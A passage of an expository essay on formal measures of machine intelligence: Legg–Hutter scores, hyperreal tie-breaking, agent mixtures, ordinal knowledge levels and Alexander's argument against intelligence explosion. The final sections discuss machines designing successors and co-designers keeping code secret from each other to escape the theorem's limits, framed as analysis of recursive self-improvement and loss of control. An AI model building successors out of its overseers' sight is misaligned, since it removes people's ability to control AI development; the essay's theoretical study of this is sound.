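Now K(μ) = 1 and K(μ⁻) = 2. Every other environment is 3 bits more complex than before, so each still has the same complexity as its dual. With different numbers of zeros, the same method can give μ and μ⁻ any two different complexities.

Consider a self-dual agent π on this machine. Its results cancel in every matched pair, and in an environment that is its own dual its expected total is 0. Only μ and μ⁻ are left:

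Υ(π) = 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ) + 2^(−K(μ⁻)) V(π,μ⁻)
= (2^(−K(μ)) − 2^(−K(μ⁻))) V(π,μ)

The second line follows because V(π,μ⁻) = −V(π,μ) when π is its own dual. With complexities 1 and 2, the factor is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

This gives exact values for a sum that usually seems impossible to calculate. Suppose μ gives a reward α at the start and nothing afterwards, whatever the agent does. Every self-dual agent scores α/4, so if α is 1, an agent that does nothing has an intelligence of 1/4. Swapping the programs "1" and "01" changes its intelligence to −1/4. The choice of reference machine therefore determines whether even an idle agent's score is positive, negative or zero.

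### The Garden of Eden

Alexander and Pedersen use this machine to turn a puzzle about probability into one about intelligence. A Garden of Eden is an environment with one forbidden action. It gives a reward of 1 at the start, −1 the first time the agent takes the forbidden action, and 0 at all other times. The rewards total 1 if the agent never takes that action and 0 if it ever does.

Some agents take the forbidden action with a fixed probability q on every turn and otherwise take a fixed permitted action. They ignore rewards, so they are self-dual, and each one's intelligence is a quarter of its expected total reward in the Garden. After n turns, the agent still has its reward with probability (1−q)^n, which is also its expected total reward so far.

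| Turns | Expected total, q = 1% | Expected total, q = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | about 0.904 | 10^(−20) |
| 100 | about 0.366 | 10^(−200) |
| 1,000 | about 0.00004 | 10^(−2,000) |
| Limit | 0 | 0 |

The expected total shrinks to 0 for any q above 0. The 1% agent and the 99% agent therefore both have an intelligence of 0, while an agent that never sins has an intelligence of 1/4. Alexander and Pedersen find the tie paradoxical. Only the Garden affects these agents' scores, and the 1% agent is the better choice there for any finite number of turns.

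Their solution is to keep the intermediate results. For each n, add up the agent's expected rewards after n turns in all environments, with the usual weights. The resulting sequence defines a hyperreal number, which is the agent's new score. For the agents in the Garden, it is the class of the sequence ¼(1−q)^n, which begins

¼, ¼(1−q), ¼(1−q)², ¼(1−q)³, …

The 1% agent's sequence is larger at every position except the first, where the two sequences are equal. A single position can't win a vote under any free ultrafilter, so the 1% agent has the higher score whichever one you choose. Both scores are infinitely small.

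The new hyperreal score requires a slightly stricter condition on environments. Each agent's expected total reward must stay between −1 and 1 after every turn as well as in the limit, which excludes environments that give huge rewards and later take them back. Alexander and Pedersen prove that the hyperreal score is then always infinitely close to the ordinary score over the same environments. It can therefore break ties but never reverse a ranking, so it doesn't reduce the influence of the reference machine.

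How it breaks a tie can also depend on the ultrafilter. Suppose agent A takes the forbidden action with probability 3/4 on even-numbered turns and never on odd ones. Agent B takes it with probability 1/2 on turn 1, with probability 3/4 on later odd-numbered turns, and never on even ones. After turns 1 to 4, A's expected totals are 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/16, and B's are 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. The lead changes every turn, so which agent counts as more intelligent depends on the ultrafilter. A simpler rule would rank one agent above another if the first is ahead from some turn onwards. This puts the 1% agent above the 99% agent without any new numbers, and leaves pairs like A and B unranked.

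### Is the paradox a reason to change the numbers?

Alexander and Pedersen give two reasons not to accept the tie on the grounds that both agents are bound to sin eventually. The first is that an event with probability 1 need not be certain. Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 settles each turn. The 1% agent sins if the number is below 0.01, and the 99% agent sins if it is below 0.99. Whenever the 99% agent goes forever without sinning, so does the 1% agent, but the reverse doesn't hold. The 99% agent's sinless histories are therefore a proper subset of the 1% agent's, although both sets have probability 0. (The paper prints this inclusion backwards.) The second reason is that nobody runs an agent forever.

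The machine is also contrived. Alexander and Pedersen conjecture that familiar machines produce similar paradoxes, but they can't give an example because the sum is so hard to calculate. On a fully symmetric machine, this pair of agents would tie at exactly 0 even on the hyperreal scale, because their results in the Garden and in its dual cancel after every turn. That tie seems correct, since the forbidden action is the best one in the dual. A paradox on a symmetric machine would need agents that respond to the sign of their rewards.

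Discounting would also remove the paradox. If each turn's delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, the 1% agent's expected total in the Garden is about 0.84 and the 99% agent's is about 0.05. Alexander and Pedersen acknowledge this, but answer that Legg and Hutter had good reasons not to discount. Legg and Hutter's main objection was that the discount factor is arbitrary, but they also describe a version without one, in which the reward in cycle i is weighted by 1/i², so the agent's planning horizon grows in proportion to its age. They found this version attractive and chose another approach only because it was simpler and more general. Weighting rewards this way would also distinguish the two agents, so the Garden of Eden supports it at least as well as it supports using hyperreal numbers.

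Finally, nobody can construct the free ultrafilter that the hyperreal score requires. Alexander and Pedersen reply that the ordinary score is already impossible to compute. They add that simulating the two agents for finitely many turns would show the 1% agent ahead, as the hyperreal score predicts. This is true, but the simulation uses only the finite totals, so it equally supports any other method of comparing those totals.

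### What holds for every reference machine

Some of Alexander's results don't depend on the weights. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) consider every measure that adds up an agent's expected rewards across environments with fixed, non-negative weights. Borrowing from sortition, the practice of choosing officials by lot, they imagine an agent that draws lots once, before the interaction begins, to choose one of several agents, and then acts as that agent throughout. If it chooses agent πᵢ with probability wᵢ, its expected total should be the average of the agents' totals, weighted by those probabilities.

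The formal framework has no room for the draw, because an agent is a function of the history and the draw isn't part of the history. The mixture therefore has to infer from its own past actions which agent it is probably acting as. Let Pᵢ(h) be the probability that πᵢ would take the actions in h, given the observations and rewards in h. After h, the mixture takes action a with probability

(w₁P₁(ha) + … + wₙPₙ(ha)) / (w₁P₁(h) + … + wₙPₙ(h)),

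where ha is the history h followed by a. (If the mixture could never have reached h, it picks an action at random.)

For example, suppose one agent goes left with probability 0.9 on every turn and another with probability 0.1, and their weights are equal. The mixture goes left on the first turn with probability 0.5. If it does, the first agent is nine times as likely as the second to be the chosen one, so the mixture goes left again with probability (½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01)/0.5 = 0.82.

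The probability of a whole series of actions is the product of the fractions for each turn. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves w₁P₁(h) + … + wₙPₙ(h). So the mixture's probability of producing any history is exactly the weighted average of the members' probabilities. Its expected total in any environment and its intelligence are therefore also weighted averages of theirs.

A mixture is thus never more intelligent than its best member or less intelligent than its worst. Unlike the team in the previous section, it can't choose the member that suits the environment, but its members' weaknesses also can't compound each other.

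Mixtures also strengthen the case for symmetry. An equal mixture of an agent and its dual is self-dual. If a measure gives every self-dual agent 0, then ½Υ(π) + ½Υ(π⁻) = 0, so the agent and its dual must have opposite scores. The premise must hold for all self-dual agents, but it is less obvious for them than for agents that ignore rewards. Suppose a measure counts a single environment, in which the size of the first reward indicates which way the agent should turn. The measure could give 0 to every agent that ignores rewards and still give a positive score to a self-dual agent that uses this information.

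It also follows that no environment can give every deterministic agent a higher expected total reward than every agent that randomises. An equal mixture of "always left" and "always right" randomises its first move, but its expected total is halfway between theirs, so it can't be below both. More generally, Alexander and colleagues prove that an environment can give all the agents in some set higher expected totals than all other agents, or all lower ones, only if mixing agents from the set never produces an agent outside it, and mixing agents from outside the set never produces an agent in it.

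The lottery also works for environments. If the weights add up to 1 and expected totals stay between −1 and 1 after every turn, there is a single environment in which every agent's expected total equals its intelligence. In effect, this environment draws another at random and sticks to it. (For the original Legg–Hutter measure, whose rewards are never negative, this is true up to a constant factor.) Alexander's earlier argument against relying on one environment doesn't apply, because it assumed that the environment was deterministic.

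Mixtures also limit what an agent can gain from randomness. Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.6 at some point it can reach, and two copies differ from it only in using probabilities of 0.61 and 0.59 there. The original scores the same as an equal mixture of the copies, so its intelligence is halfway between theirs, and one of them must be at least as intelligent as the original. An agent that randomises can therefore never be strictly more intelligent than every agent close to it. Alexander and colleagues conclude that designers gain nothing by giving agents expensive sources of true randomness.

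All of this assumes that environments react only to what the agent does. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) also allow environments that simulate the agent and react to what it would do in other situations. In one of them, a button appears on a quarter of the turns, and pressing it earns a point. On every other turn, the agent loses a point if it would have pressed a button had there been one, so the best policy is never to press. They propose measuring self-reflection by the weighted sum of an agent's scores across such environments. This measure also depends on the reference machine, and it can give different scores to two agents whose actual behaviour never differs.

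## Measuring a machine by the ordinals it knows

Legg–Hutter intelligence depends on what an agent does, but in his 2019 work on knowing agents, Alexander measures what a machine knows. The machine he imagines sits in an empty room, receives no observations or rewards, and does nothing but list facts forever.

The machine's score is an ordinal. The ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. ω comes after all the finite numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and eventually ω·3, ω² and far beyond. There is no largest ordinal, but counting down from any ordinal always ends after finitely many steps. For example, the first step down from ω lands on a finite number, which leaves only finitely many more steps.

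### Programs that stand for ordinals

Alexander wanted a simple model of machines that create machines. "A program that prints programs" captures only the ability to write programs, and "a program that prints programs that print programs" adds only one more layer. He therefore defined a collection that includes every layer. A program is an ordinal notation if everything it prints is also an ordinal notation. Formally, the notations are the smallest collection that obeys this rule, which excludes a program that prints only itself, for example. Each notation stands for the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

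| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print("End") | The program for 0 | 1 |
| Print("Print("End")") | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that starts with "End" and adds another "Print" each time | The programs for 0, 1, 2, … | ω |
| Print(the program for ω) | The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| The same loop, starting with the program for ω | The programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, … | ω·2 |
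| A loop that builds each of these loops from the last | The programs for ω, ω·2, ω·3, … | ω² |

No program can list all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a notation, because it would print only notations. It would then have to print itself, so its ordinal would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

### An agent's level

A mechanical knowing agent is an idealized knower. Everything it knows is true, it knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and a computer program could list all of its knowledge. The agents share a language in which they can state that a program is an ordinal notation, that one program prints another, or that some agent knows something.

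*Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a practical definition of knowledge for machines that can understand English. A machine knows a sentence if it would eventually list that sentence after someone ordered it to list everything it knows and then cut it off from the world. Alexander rejects the simpler test of asking "Do you know this, yes or no?" A program could compute the machine's answers to that question, but no program can decide which sentences follow from the axioms of arithmetic. A machine that never claimed to know a falsehood would therefore have to deny knowing some axiom, or else claim to know both A and "if A then B" while denying that it knows B. An endless list avoids this problem because a sentence can appear on it at any time.

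An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal whose program it knows to be an ordinal notation. The agent must know that the program is a notation, not just be able to write it. If an agent recognises each of the programs for 0, 1, 2, … separately but never concludes that all of them are notations, its level is ω. An agent that does draw this conclusion also knows that the program for ω is a notation, so its level is higher than ω.

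Every agent's level has a notation. Some program lists all the notations the agent knows, and that program is itself a notation for the smallest ordinal greater than all those they stand for, which is the agent's level. The agent can't know that this program is a notation, because the agent's level would then be greater than itself, which is impossible.

### Is this intelligence?

Alexander argues that naming large ordinals takes pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalise. Going from ω + 1 to ω + 2 and ω + 3 is routine, but to reach ω·2 you have to see the pattern and write a program for it. Then ω·3 and ω·4 are routine, and ω² requires another new program. A machine can keep repeating the technique that got it to some height, but getting substantially higher requires a new idea. He informally conjectures that each such leap requires strictly greater intelligence than the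 ones before it.

Alexander also compares a measure of intelligence to a ladder. A ladder is poor if many machines can reach its top, or if some machine can climb it without limit, as strong enough predictors can on Hibbard's scale. No machine can climb the whole ladder of ordinals, because no program can list all the ordinal notations.

One objection is that the level measures only one kind of mathematical knowledge. Alexander largely concedes this, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. He also acknowledges that some very intelligent people have never heard of ordinals. He answers that a general intelligence should be able to attempt any well-defined task, including this one, so the level measures at least one aspect of its ability.

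A machine can also reach a high level without having any ideas. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent knows that ε₀ (the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on) is an ordinal because it trusts a mathematics professor who said so. If a program p stands for the level of some agent, however brilliant, then a dull machine that knows only basic logic and the fact that p is a notation has a higher level than that agent. Alexander says that his ladder avoids a familiar problem with IQ tests, that somebody can always write an otherwise unintelligent program that dominates a given test. No program dominates the whole ladder, but an unintelligent one can still beat any particular agent by memorising one fact.

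### Total endorsement

The level is more useful for proving theorems about what agents can know about each other. Agent A totally endorses agent B if A knows two things:

- B is truthful. For every statement, A knows that if B knows it, then it is true.
- Which programs list B's knowledge. For every property that the language can express, A knows a program that lists exactly the things that B knows to have that property.

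Suppose the agents also know the basic rule that a program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation. Then whenever A totally endorses B, A has a higher level than B. The proof is short:

1. A knows a program p that lists exactly the programs that B knows to be notations.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything p lists really is a notation.
3. By the basic rule, A knows that p is a notation too.
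4. p stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it lists, which is B's level.
5. A therefore knows a notation for B's level, so A's own level is higher.

The converse is false, since an agent can have a higher level than another without knowing the other's code or truthfulness.

So there can't be an infinite chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because their levels would form an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals, and no such sequence exists. The result isn't stated in terms of levels, so it holds even if you don't accept them as a measure of intelligence.

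The result depends on the agents having a concept of ordinal notations. In *Self-referential theories* (2020), Alexander studies the same question with mathematical theories in place of agents. He shows that in the language of ordinary arithmetic, which has no term for the ordinal notations, there are infinite descending chains of true theories, each of which includes statements of the next one's truth and code. The proof is by contradiction and doesn't construct a chain. If there were none, one could define the computable orderings without infinite descents using only arithmetic and a notion of arithmetical truth, which logicians already knew was impossible. Other logicians have given similar constructions, and Alexander replies that these work only in weaker languages than an AGI would understand. That seems fair for agents as idealized as these.

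### Why a machine can't endorse itself

No agent that knows the basic rule can totally endorse itself, because it would then have a higher level than itself. The logician William Reinhardt reached a similar conclusion in 1985 without using ordinals. He showed that a suitably idealized machine can't know both that it is truthful and which program it is.

*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) follows Reinhardt in separating three claims about an idealized mind: that it is a machine, that it knows it is a machine, and that it knows which machine it is. Reinhardt's theorem rules out only the last, and only for a mind that knows its own truthfulness, a condition people often omit when they shorten the result to "a machine can't know its own code". Timothy Carlson later proved that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some machine, without knowing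 which.

By contrast, *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2013) constructs a machine that knows its own code but doesn't know that everything it knows is true. For each number n, Alexander takes a set of axioms that includes arithmetic, some basic principles about knowledge, and the statement "what I know is exactly what program n lists". This statement is false for most n. But Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory, guarantees that for some n, program n lists exactly what follows from the axioms that mention n. The machine with those axioms knows its own code, and everything it knows is true, but it doesn't know the latter because the axioms don't include that claim. Alexander cautions that results of this kind don't automatically carry over to AGIs, since a knowing machine that has some property need not be generally intelligent.

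A machine that knows its own code could print a copy of itself, and the copy would have the same level. This doesn't violate the rule that endorsers outrank the agents they endorse, because the machine doesn't totally endorse the copy. To do so, it would have to know that the copy is truthful. It would then know the same about itself, which Reinhardt's theorem rules out for a machine that knows its own code.

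### The argument about intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of machines, each of which designs a more intelligent successor. Alexander uses the theorem to argue for scepticism about it. Suppose machine X designs machine Y without help. X presumably knows Y's code. If X wants Y to be highly intelligent, X will make sure that Y doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods, so X knows that Y is truthful. X therefore totally endorses Y and, by the theorem, Y's level is lower than X's. Alexander sees this idea anticipated in Kurt Gödel's remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". On these assumptions, not even the first step of an explosion can happen, and a line of machines that design their successors this way must eventually end.

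Alexander extends the argument to several variations. It holds even if Y is far too slow or computationally demanding for X to simulate, because X can reason about Y's code without running it. X pastes the code into a general program that would list whatever a given machine knows, and reasons about the resulting program. X might also choose at random among several designs. To know that the chosen machine will be truthful, X must know that every candidate is truthful, so each candidate has a lower level than X. A machine that rewrites itself counts as the parent of the new version.

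Machines that work together may be able to escape the theorem. Suppose X and X′ each write part of Y and keep their code secret from each other. If they trust each other, both can trust Y, but neither knows all of its code, so the theorem doesn't apply. This reminded Alexander of the Knight–Darwin Law in biology, named after Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin, which rules out an endless line of organisms that each have a single parent. His version for AGIs rules out an infinite sequence of truthful machines in which each creates the next, knows its code and knows that it is truthful. If the machines always know that their children are truthful, and a lone creator always knows its child's code, an endless line must include occasional children with more than one parent.

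Secrecy matters more here than the number of parents, because two designers who showed each other their code would each be in the position of a lone designer. Secrecy removes the obstacle in the proof, but it gives no reason to expect the child to have a higher level than its parents.

A common ancestor may still limit the child Y. If a single machine X₀ created both X and X′, then X₀ may be able to work out Y's code and truthfulness from what it knows about X and X′. Y's level could then be higher than those of both its parents, but not higher than that of X₀. The same reasoning seems to apply to later generations as long as nothing from outside enters the family. Alexander suggests that people who want robust AGIs might create a wide variety of them, while people who worry about losing control might limit the variety, or even build only one.

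### How much the argument rules out

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem only rules out an endless line of machines, and the decline can take any finite number of generations. A machine at level ω could have a child at level 1,000,000, which leaves room for a million more generations. (A machine that can tell what a one-line "Print" program does never has a finite level above 0, since it can always add another "Print" to a notation it knows. But the same thing can happen at higher levels, where a machine at level ω² could have a child at level ω·1,000,000.) The theorem therefore gives little reassurance to someone worried about the first ten generations.

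A machine with a lower level can also have greater practical ability. Alexander points out that a child could run faster than its parent and solve problems better, although he thinks its knowledge "must degenerate" over the generations without outside help. The level doesn't depend on speed, because it is based on what an agent would list if it had forever. Two machines that run the same program have the same level even if one is a million times faster. People who expect an intelligence explosion are mostly concerned with what machines could do in a limited time, so a series of machines with falling levels could still be the explosion they expect.

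The most doubtful assumption is that the designer knows its creation is truthful. A designer can intend a machine to be truthful, or test it and find no errors, without knowing that it will never assert a falsehood. Reading its code isn't enough either, because no general method can determine from a program whether it will ever print a given sentence.

A designer that doesn't know whether its machine is truthful can create one that outranks it. Suppose X has good evidence, but no proof, that a program p stands for X's own level. X designs Y to know everything X knows, and adds the axiom that p is a notation. If the axiom is true, Y is truthful and has a higher level than X, even though X worked alone and knows every line of Y's code. The theorem therefore limits only which machines a designer can know to be truthful. Each such step risks adding a false axiom. If each new axiom has an independent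 99% chance of being true, the chance that a hundred of them are all true is about 37%.

The assumptions also do not describe how AI systems now help to build their successors. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, in interviews for OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra and said that the coding agent Codex helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. People and machines thus design the model together, and none of them can prove that it asserts only truths.

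Machines that learn from the world raise a further problem. A parent may know its child's code at the start, but the child can then read a textbook and learn about ordinals the parent has never considered. Alexander replies that at any moment the child has made only finitely many observations, so one could tell the parent exactly what they were before comparing the two. If the parent also knows that the child is still truthful after learning from those observations, the parent will have the higher level.

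But this compares the child with a better-informed parent. The original parent, which never saw the textbook, may have a lower level than the child, and that is enough for a step in an intelligence explosion. The ban on infinite chains doesn't rule out an explosion either, because only finitely many generations exist at any one moment. Each machine's level can rise as it learns, so the levels of successive generations, each measured later than the last, don't have to fall.
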